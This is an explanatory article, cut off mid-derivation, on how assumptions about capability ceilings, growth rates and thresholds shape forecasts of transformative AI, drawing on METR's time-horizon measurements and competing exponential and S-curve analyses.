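# Capability ceilings and rates of progress in forecasts of transformative AI

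## How a ceiling and a growth rate set an arrival date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, often transformative AI, which would change the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasters name a single year. Others give a probability for every year and report the median, the year by which they think the milestone has an even chance of having arrived. Forecasts of transformative AI rest on assumptions about the rate of progress, which is how fast AI capability grows, and the capability ceiling, which is the highest level that AI of a given kind could reach however long progress continued. An error in the rate moves the date roughly in proportion. An error in the ceiling may change nothing, add several years, or mean that AI never reaches the milestone, depending on how close the ceiling is to the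 level the milestone requires.

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a philanthropic funder. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it loosely as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one that AI could meet in several ways, none of which requires a machine that can do everything a person can. AI would qualify if it could, unaided, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that went on to drive such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of total wages, for about what human workers cost. An AI technology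 such as autonomous weapons would qualify if it drove the transition itself.

The wording of a milestone greatly affects its forecast date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. For "full automation of labor", a similar-sounding milestone, the median was 2116. The review also distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into products and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, though software can spread much faster. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects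 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Most quantitative models forecast the capability but not its spread through the economy.

### Replacing the milestone with a threshold

An impact "as large as the Industrial Revolution" can't be plotted year by year. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often make this more precise by requiring a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. No such acceleration has begun, so there is no trend to extend. Modellers therefore pick a quantity with a track record and choose a threshold, the level at which they will treat the milestone as reached.

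The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The modellers extend a published trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and guess what length would amount to an Automated Coder. The forecast depends heavily on that guess, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, was unsure whether the threshold should be tasks of one month or 100 years.

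Three quantities do most of this work.

**Time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The evaluation group METR, whose measurements most forecasters use, gives AI agents software tasks that skilled people have also attempted. For each AI, it fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

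**Effective compute** is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In an example from Open Philanthropy, one operation of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Forecasters can then express a threshold as the amount of effective compute needed to reach it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates effective compute from investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, compares it with such a requirement, and gives a probability for each year that someone will train transformative AI.

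**Automation fraction** is the share of the tasks in a job, such as AI research, that AI can do. Forecasters usually estimate it from effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, has a module that maps the stock of effective compute to the tasks AI can automate. The fraction also affects uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up people's work. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people must still do the rest, the work goes 1/(1−f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

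### Three ways to grow

Write H for the quantity, H₀ for its level today, H\* for the threshold and t for time. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = gH, \qquad H(t) = H_0\,e^{gt}$$

The growth rate g fixes the doubling time, which is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling K:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = gH\left(1-\frac{H}{K}\right), \qquad H(t) = \frac{K}{1+\frac{K-H_0}{H_0}\,e^{-gt}}$$

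Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats this as exponential growth minus a damping term, which starts out tiny and comes to dominate. When H is a tenth of K, the percentage growth rate has dropped by only a tenth. When H is half of K, the rate has dropped by half. This is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.

Superexponential growth is growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The form that modellers use most is hyperbolic:

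$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kH^{r}\ (r>1), \qquad H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{t}{t_s}\right)^{-\frac{1}{r-1}}, \qquad t_s = \frac{H_0^{\,1-r}}{k(r-1)}$$

Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. At r of about 1.15, every doubling is 10% shorter, and the total time for all of them is finite, so the curve reaches infinity at the date tₛ. Some superexponential curves never do. Ord's example is growth in proportion to H·ln H, which eventually overtakes any exponential but is finite at every date. For the curves that do reach infinity, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow them all the way. The formula is meant to describe the growth before something stops it.

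### From growth to a date

One rule gives the arrival time for all of these. The time needed for each small step upward is the size of the step divided by the speed at that height, so the total is

$$T = \int_{H_0}^{H^*} \frac{dH}{f(H)}$$

where f(H) is the speed of growth at level H. For the exponential, f(H) = gH and the integral comes to

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

This is distance over speed, with the distance in doublings. For the logistic, 1/f(H) splits into two simple fractions, 1/H and 1/(K−H), each divided by g, and integrating them gives

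$$T = \frac{1}{g}\left[\ln\frac{H^*}{K-H^*}-\ln\frac{H_0}{K-H_0}\right]$$

The same expression, rearranged, is easier to read:

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{H^*}{H_0} + \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{K-H_0}{K-H^*}$$

The first term is the exponential answer again. The second is the delay that the ceiling causes.

Differentiating shows how far each assumption moves the date. In both cases ∂T/∂g = −T/g. A growth rate 10% higher therefore brings the date about 9% nearer, with or without a ceiling. For the ceiling itself,

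$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial K} = -\frac{H^*-H_0}{g\,(K-H_0)(K-H^*)}$$

and the factor K−H\*, the gap between ceiling and threshold, does most of the work here. When the gap is wide the whole expression is close to zero. As the gap closes, the expression grows without limit.

The arrival date also depends on the threshold. On an exponential, ∂T/∂H\* = 1/(gH\*), so each doubling of the threshold adds one doubling time. Kokotajlo's thresholds of one month and 100 years differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings. At a doubling time of four months, that difference alone moves the arrival date by about three and a half years. With a ceiling, the sensitivity is K/(gH\*(K−H\*)), which also grows without bound as the threshold nears the ceiling.

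### A worked illustration

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published forecast. Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 10 hours, and a forecaster sets the threshold at 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. The time horizon must then grow by a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings. The table gives the months until arrival for two doubling times. In the cases with a ceiling, "doubling time" means the doubling time far below the ceiling, before growth starts to slow.

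| Ceiling on the time horizon | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 54 |
| 20,000 hours | 31 | 55 |
| 4,000 hours | 35 | 60 |
| 2,200 hours | 44 | 78 |
| 2,020 hours | 57 | 100 |
| 2,000 hours or less | never | never |

When the ceiling is far above the threshold, the arrival date depends almost entirely on the growth rate. At the faster pace, a ceiling of 20,000 hours delays arrival by 0.6 months. If the forecaster is wrong by a factor of two and the true ceiling is 10,000 hours, arrival is delayed by less than another month. Mistaking a 7-month doubling time for a 4-month one makes the forecast almost two years too early.

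The delay grows as the ceiling comes down toward the threshold. A ceiling at twice the threshold (the 4,000-hour row) puts the threshold exactly at the inflection point and delays arrival by about one doubling time. With a ceiling of 2,200 hours, the delay is nearly 14 months. In month 31, when the AI would reach 2,000 hours without a ceiling, it is at only a little over 1,000. In this example, a 1% error in the ceiling and a 1% error in the rate move the date equally when the ceiling is near 2,270 hours, some 13 or 14% above the threshold. Below that, the date is more sensitive to the ceiling. At 2,020 hours, raising the ceiling by 1% brings arrival forward by about four months, while raising the rate by 1% brings it forward by about half a month.

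If the ceiling is 2,000 hours or less, there is no arrival date. If it equals the threshold, the curve approaches 2,000 hours but never reaches it, and the integral for T is infinite. If it is lower, the curve levels off below the threshold, and a two-week doubling time would only get the AI to its plateau sooner. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to a ceiling at or below the threshold therefore has to give at least a 20% chance to "never", however fast they assume progress will be.

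Superexponential growth brings arrival earlier in the same example. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, arrival comes after 22 months instead of 31, and the curve goes vertical at month 40. The exact threshold also matters much less. Raising it a hundredfold, to 200,000 hours, delays arrival by nine months, compared with 27 on the plain exponential. However, Ord shows that subtracting a damping term from a superexponential law produces a plateau, just as it does for an exponential, so the curve still never crosses the threshold if the ceiling is at or below it.

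### Three things people call a ceiling

In arguments about timelines the word "ceiling" covers three different things, and each enters the formulas in a different place, or not at all.

A capability ceiling is the K of the logistic, and it need not be a limit on intelligence itself. Ord lists several places where progress could level off. Even an ideal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game or fail to predict a chaotic system. Silicon chips may reach their limit far below what physics permits, and neural networks far below the best that the same compute could support. Training data may also lack information that certain skills need, especially knowledge that people do not put into words. Most of these ceilings apply to one way of building AI, and a new approach could raise them. Two forecasters may therefore agree on K for today's systems and still give very different dates, because one expects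 a plateau "for current methods" and the other expects progress to continue through new methods.

A measure's ceiling is the highest score it can register, which for many tests is 100%. Time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR needs long tasks to measure long horizons, and it warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. In the illustration above, a test with that limit would become unreliable less than one doubling after the starting point. When scores level off because a test has run out of hard questions, the plateau is no evidence about K, but the forecaster can no longer use the test to track progress toward the threshold.

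An input limit is a bound on the compute, money, people or data that can go into building AI. AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruiting and energy among the possible obstacles to growth, and treats them separately from the limits of intelligence, which matter much later in its model. An input limit lowers g, so capability keeps rising, but more slowly. If, in the illustration, a chip shortage lengthens the doubling time from four months to twelve after the first year, arrival takes about 68 months even without a capability ceiling, which is longer than with a ceiling 1% above the threshold. AI still reaches the threshold eventually, unless inputs stop growing and algorithms also stop improving. Ord makes a similar distinction for AI that improves itself. Only a cap on the level of capability flattens the curve, because growth remains exponential under a cap on its percentage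 rate.

### The scale on which the curve bends

Forecasters who agree that growth follows an S-curve still have to decide which quantity the curve describes. That choice can shift the forecast arrival date by months or leave the forecast with no arrival date.

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which means exponential growth in hours. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons in raw hours by minimising the squared error. A miss of half an hour then counts the same for an AI with a horizon of minutes as for one with a horizon of hours, so the latest few models largely determine the curve's shape. METR's logarithmic scale gives early models as much influence as late ones, because a miss by a factor of two counts the same at any horizon.

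The scale also determines where the slowdown begins. With a ceiling of 20,000 hours, an S-curve in hours has its inflection point at 10,000, so the doubling time stays close to its original value until the horizon is into the thousands. If the logarithm of hours follows the S-curve instead, between a floor of one hour and the same ceiling, the midpoint is about 141 hours. Doublings get faster until the horizon reaches that point and slower after it. With the same 10-hour start and the same present doubling time of four months, the horizon then reaches the 2,000-hour threshold after about 24 months, earlier than on the exponential. With a ceiling of 2,200 hours, the S-curve in logarithms takes about 49 months and the S-curve in hours about 44. The same ceiling and present growth rate thus give different dates on the two scales, and neither scale consistently gives the later date.

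A further option is to put no ceiling on effective compute and draw the S-curve on the automation fraction. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, does this with

$$f = \frac{1}{1+\left(E_{\text{half}}/E\right)^{v}}$$

where E is effective compute, E_half is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, and v sets how quickly capability turns into automation. Kwa gives two reasons for the logistic. It is the simplest curve that keeps a fraction between 0 and 1, and past the halfway mark it makes each further unit of progress automate a constant share of whatever work remains. Here K is 100%. Going from 50% to 99% takes anywhere from a thousandfold to a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute, across the range of v that the note considers plausible.

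The note's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. It gives no date for 100% because its curve approaches that ceiling without reaching it. The AI Futures Project uses a logistic curve for coding with a ceiling of 105%, a figure Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. Although automation above 100% has no meaning, the extra five percentage points let the curve reach 100% at a finite level of effective compute, so the model can give a date for automating every coding task.

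A curve can also look finite on one scale and infinite on another. Chess programs' ratings on the standard Elo scale have risen roughly linearly, but the scale is logarithmic, and Ord notes that the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Ord's other example is reliability, which an engineer may record as the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake or as the percentage of answers it gets right. If the percentage reaches 100, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, although nothing impossible has happened. Ord considers time horizon a measure of roughly this kind. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI could complete the benchmark's sort of task, at any length, without failing. Such an AI could still be poor at learning on the job or at original thinking, which the benchmark does not test.

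## The view that the rate decides: extending a steady trend

Forecasters who extend a trend usually leave the capability ceiling out of the calculation. They can accept that AI has a ceiling as long as it lies too far above their threshold to matter, so the growth rate is the only assumption worth arguing over. Their case depends on how steady exponential growth has been since 2019 and on how earlier extensions of the trend have turned out. They usually extend the trend in METR's time horizon, so their forecasts depend heavily on how METR estimates it.

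### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program could mark. A person needs 30 seconds or less for 66 of them, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, including fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and making a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster (eight hours). The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems, to which METR assigns eight hours each.

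Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average then did the tasks while being timed, spending 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timing. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since people failed many of them more than half the time.

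Next, AI agents (a language model plus software that lets it run commands) tried each task about eight times, and METR counted each run as a success or a failure. The success curve that METR fits for each AI is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The regression estimates h and β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, an AI's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, an AI with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes has an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task and a 20% chance on a task of about nine hours.

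Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date d and fitted a straight line:

$$\ln h = a + b\,d$$

The slope b is the growth rate, which gives the doubling time. To see how much this estimate depended on the particular tasks and runs in the data, METR resampled them at random 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. The method assumes that the time a task takes a human is a fair stand-in for its difficulty. In an outside reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the logarithm of human time predicted difficulty for AI well overall, with a kink between two and 30 minutes.

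### Seven months per doubling

The time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons accounted for at least 96% of their variation. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an outside analysis, treats this "strikingly clear" trend as a sign that the measure tracks something real.

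Each measurement is much less certain than the trend. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every AI's horizon comes out too long, but all the points move up together and the slope hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope more than any one AI's horizon.

The slope affects the forecast more than the starting horizon does. The paper's example starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and extends a 218-day doubling time to a horizon of one month, which takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would reach the one-month horizon 0.6 years later, whereas a true doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

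The team also checked whether the trend depended on their choices. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, about as often as the 50% horizon. They scored their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as a changing environment or a scoring rule that the instructions leave vague. AI agents did worse on messy tasks, but between January 2023 and May 2025 their success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the cleaner and the messier group. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real programming problems, the doubling time was only about 70 days, though the team suspected that poor time estimates for the easy problems had exaggerated the speed. METR later found similar exponential trends outside software, starting from different levels.

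A straight line in raw hours fitted badly, as did a hyperbolic curve. METR considered a logistic, the S-curve with a ceiling, but declined to fit one. Its researchers wrote that the early part of a logistic looks just like an exponential, so until growth slows it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether a plateau will come. Ge and colleagues, who fitted their own S-curve with a turning point in June 2025, say METR fitted one that turns far in the future, but the appendix they cite contains no such fit or turning date. METR made the weaker claim that it had seen no slowdown and that small differences in the early data produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, K, but it is not evidence that K is large.

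### Time Horizon 1.1

By late 2025 the best AIs could do most of the original tasks. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised 53 that had problems with their instructions, scoring or time estimates. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, and retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier.

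The new suite gave a faster recent trend and left the long one where it was.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long trend mixes old and new estimates, because METR did not retest models from before 2023. The often-quoted doubling time of "about four months" is the estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The previous estimate was 165 days. It fell because two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth with no change in the AIs, so the slope is less secure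 than the 2025 paper had suggested.

The suite also has few long tasks. People had timed only five of the 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about five hours, ran from under three hours to 12 hours, although this was narrower than before. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most of the reasonable alternative ways of fitting the same data lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but generally keep them inside the published intervals.

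### From the trend to a date

Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one month, or 167 working hours, for two reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month would exceed people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also take roughly a month to settle in and start being useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Their trend reached the threshold in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had put it in late 2029, using a 212-day doubling time and no data from o3. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, the trend would reach the threshold in 2027 or even late 2026.

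The dates below apply the three Time Horizon 1.1 doubling times to a later starting point, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working year is 2,000 hours and a working life is 40 years. The dates come from arithmetic, and nobody has published them as a forecast.

| Threshold | 196-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
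| One month (167 hours) | early 2028 | mid-2027 | early 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | early 2030 | late 2028 | late 2027 |
| A working life (80,000 hours) | late 2032 | mid-2030 | early 2029 |

Raising the threshold from a month to a working life multiplies it by almost 480 but adds only 8.9 doublings, which take 4.8 years at the slowest pace and 2.2 at the fastest. For any one threshold, the choice between the 2019 trend and the 2024 trend moves the date by one to nearly four years. Error in the starting level matters less. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the low end instead of 12 hours makes every date in the middle column about five months later, and starting from the high end makes every date about 11 months earlier.

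The longer thresholds may be less distinct than they look in the table. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, argues that people almost always break a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks, which different people can do in parallel. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on software projects of any size, with some AIs managing others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. If it works even moderately well, a forecaster can use a lower threshold, which makes the predicted date earlier.

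Published forecasts also change with the measured rate. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The reasons included the switch to Time Horizon 1.1, results from newer models and revised judgements.

### How past extrapolations have fared

On 14 January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was just under five hours. She started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent speed-up was real.

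Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later. METR first put its horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected a modelling mistake and lowered the figure to 12. That was half of Cotra's median forecast, with more than ten months of the year left. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 12 hours in February would become about 35 by the end of December. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by year's end. She had relied on the trend but chosen the wrong period to extend. She calculated that extending the trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and extending the 2025 trend alone would have given 54.

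It is hard to tell how wrong the forecast was, because METR's test was running out of hard tasks. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four on every attempt. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR can't put an upper limit on an AI's horizon unless the test includes tasks the AI fails as well as tasks it passes. The jump in early 2026 could therefore be partly a statistical artefact. Time Horizon 1.1 is unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't confirm a horizon of 24 hours, let alone 100.

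Another test of extrapolation doesn't depend on METR's tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, reflects how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weak models, hard ones distinguish between strong models, and models that took both link the two ends of the scale. The series can therefore continue after a benchmark reaches its maximum. The researchers gave the statistical model no information about dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading AIs rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year.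 GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. On this scale, a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, here with a doubling time of four to five months.

They then asked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the line. The extrapolation came out slightly below what AI achieved over the next year. The researchers had chosen the least favourable cutoff they could, just before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lifted the frontier. The small error despite that change is good evidence for the method, but the test covers only one year. When the researchers searched the whole series for a break, they found one in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. The break may be noise, because the same search wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If it is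 real, a forecaster who fitted the older data would have predicted the right kind of curve but only about half the actual rate of progress.

Extrapolators sometimes forecast too much progress. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark she considered. A more serious objection is that the trend may describe performance on tests better than performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the METR trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict.

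The effect on a forecast depends on whether AI performance on real work lags by a fixed factor or improves at a slower rate. Kwa and colleagues had already found that their contractors took five to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers to fix problems in METR's code, and that AI performance matched the contractors' times. If the gap stays at 18-fold, the forecast date moves back by about four doublings, or a year and a half at 131 days each, and the trend then continues. A slower rate adds a further delay for every doubling still needed. Naam's evidence suggests a slower rate, but it covers four months at one company.

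### Why a distant ceiling seems a safe assumption

This view assumes less about the ceiling than it may appear to. In the earlier illustration, a ceiling ten times the threshold delayed arrival by less than three weeks. A forecaster with a one-month threshold therefore only has to believe that AI could reach a horizon of about ten months of human work. If the threshold is a working life, the same margin requires a ceiling of 400 working years. The assumption is modest for the shortest thresholds in the table above and bolder for longer ones, so forecasts that define transformative AI by long projects carry more risk from a ceiling than forecasters may intend.

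One reason for confidence is that the thresholds come from human work. People finish month-long and year-long projects, so no general limit on intelligence rules out tasks of those lengths, although a limit on present methods might. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate. Anyone who expects such an AI eventually therefore accepts that the horizon has no relevant ceiling, and disagrees only about the timing.

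People who hold this view also expect the obstacles they can identify to slow progress rather than stop it. The compute used to train leading models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that it could grow by many more factors of ten within five years. They expected this to slow the trend somewhat, with better algorithms partly making up for it. They also thought that training AI on long sequences of actions was more likely to raise the growth rate than lower it, and that AI could raise it further by speeding up AI research, which they expected to be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours.

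More recently, METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months. But METR said that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. Even if the conclusion is right, 12 months allows fewer than three doublings at 131 days each, which would take a 12-hour horizon to about 83 hours. Every threshold in the table is higher, so the forecaster has only the trend to go on after that. The two-year interval around the 2025 paper's date leaves out any future change in the trend and any gap between tests and real work, which the researchers blamed for most of their uncertainty.

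## The view that growth is levelling off: S-curves and successive breakthroughs

Growth could level off in the next few years, even after seven years of steady doubling. People who expect this usually think that recent growth came from a particular technique whose gains will run out. Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, made the most developed case for this view in February 2026. The title of their first version was a question, which the conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), changed to a statement.

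In their account, AI improved exponentially until about 2023 because companies trained larger models on more data. Further scaling then became too expensive and those gains faded. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, and growth continued. New techniques tend to improve very fast soon after they are introduced, so the gains since then may be a poor guide to the next few years. On this reading, the line in METR's chart stayed straight because a new technique happened to arrive as the old one faded, and extending the line assumes that a third will arrive in time.

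The history of flight has a similar pattern. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues against this view but describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it. The last, the ramjet, topped out at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough commercial or political reason to build a successor, so the record has stood ever since.

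A simpler argument for levelling off uses tests with a maximum score of 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores run from about 12% to 94%, and an exponential curve predicts too high a score for each of the latest eight models. On GDPval, which compares AI with human experts at professional tasks, the exponential would have passed 100% in April 2026. An S-curve does fit such scores better, as the essay says, but a maximum score is enough to produce that shape. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by using METR's time horizon.

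### One S-curve through 15 models

They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the capability ceiling (K in the earlier formulas), and δ₁ is the growth rate long before the ceiling matters. The inflection point is the date at which δ₁d + δ₂ equals zero. In the best fit, it falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. On this fit, the large gains from o1-preview onwards lie on the nearly straight middle stretch of the curve, where growth in hours is fastest and about to slow.

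The inflection date of 6 June also gives the ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally measured o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109. The halfway level was therefore a little over 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling between 200 and 220 minutes, or about three and a half hours. As a check, a curve with that inflection date, a ceiling of 215 minutes and an early doubling time of 84 days comes within about 13 minutes of METR's figure for each of the five models from 2025.

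### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

A single S-curve doesn't explain why growth should stop, so the researchers also built a model with two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Base ability, b, covers what a model gains from its size, data and ordinary training. Reasoning ability, r, covers what it gains from training to work through problems step by step, and the term drops out for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve over time. The two multiply because reasoning is useless without a capable base but greatly increases what such a base can achieve.

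The researchers fitted this model to AI agents' passes and failures on METR's tasks. In the fit, the inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview's release. The one for reasoning is 6 June 2026, which was still in the future when they wrote. The model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps rising while the S-curves flatten.

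The two analyses use the same measurements but put the last turning point a year apart, so much of the forecast depends on the choice of curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, found the same when it compared four curves, one of which has a ceiling.

### Why staggered S-curves can pass for an exponential

Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version. Suppose there are k techniques, each with an S-curve, and their inflection points come α units of time apart, where α is at least 2. Total capability is the product:

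$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(x-i\alpha)$$

Before time 0, f grows as e^{kx}, a pure exponential. Between the first inflection point and the last it keeps growing, roughly as

$$f(x)\approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Bigl(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\Bigr)^{2}\right)$$

After the last inflection point, at x = kα, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

For example, suppose three techniques have inflection points at years 4, 8 and 12, so that k = 3 and α = 4, and the ceiling is 1. At year 8, the first technique is at 0.982 of its maximum, the second at 0.5 and the third at 0.018, and their product is 0.0088.

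| Period | Level at the end | Growth over the period | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–4 | 0.000003 | 81,000-fold | 3 months |
| Years 4–8 | 0.0088 | 2,900-fold | 4 months |
| Years 8–12 | 0.49 | 56-fold | 8 months |
| Years 12–16 | 0.98 | 2-fold | 4 years |

On an ordinary graph, this curve looks explosive until year 12, then flattens within a few years. Two of the three techniques have already begun to slow by year 12, but the graph shows no sign of it, and an observer in year 11 would see only acceleration.

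On a logarithmic graph, the kind METR uses, the slowdown is visible much earlier. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of its parts' growth rates, and each part's rate falls from 1 to 0 as it passes its inflection point:

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)\bigr)$$

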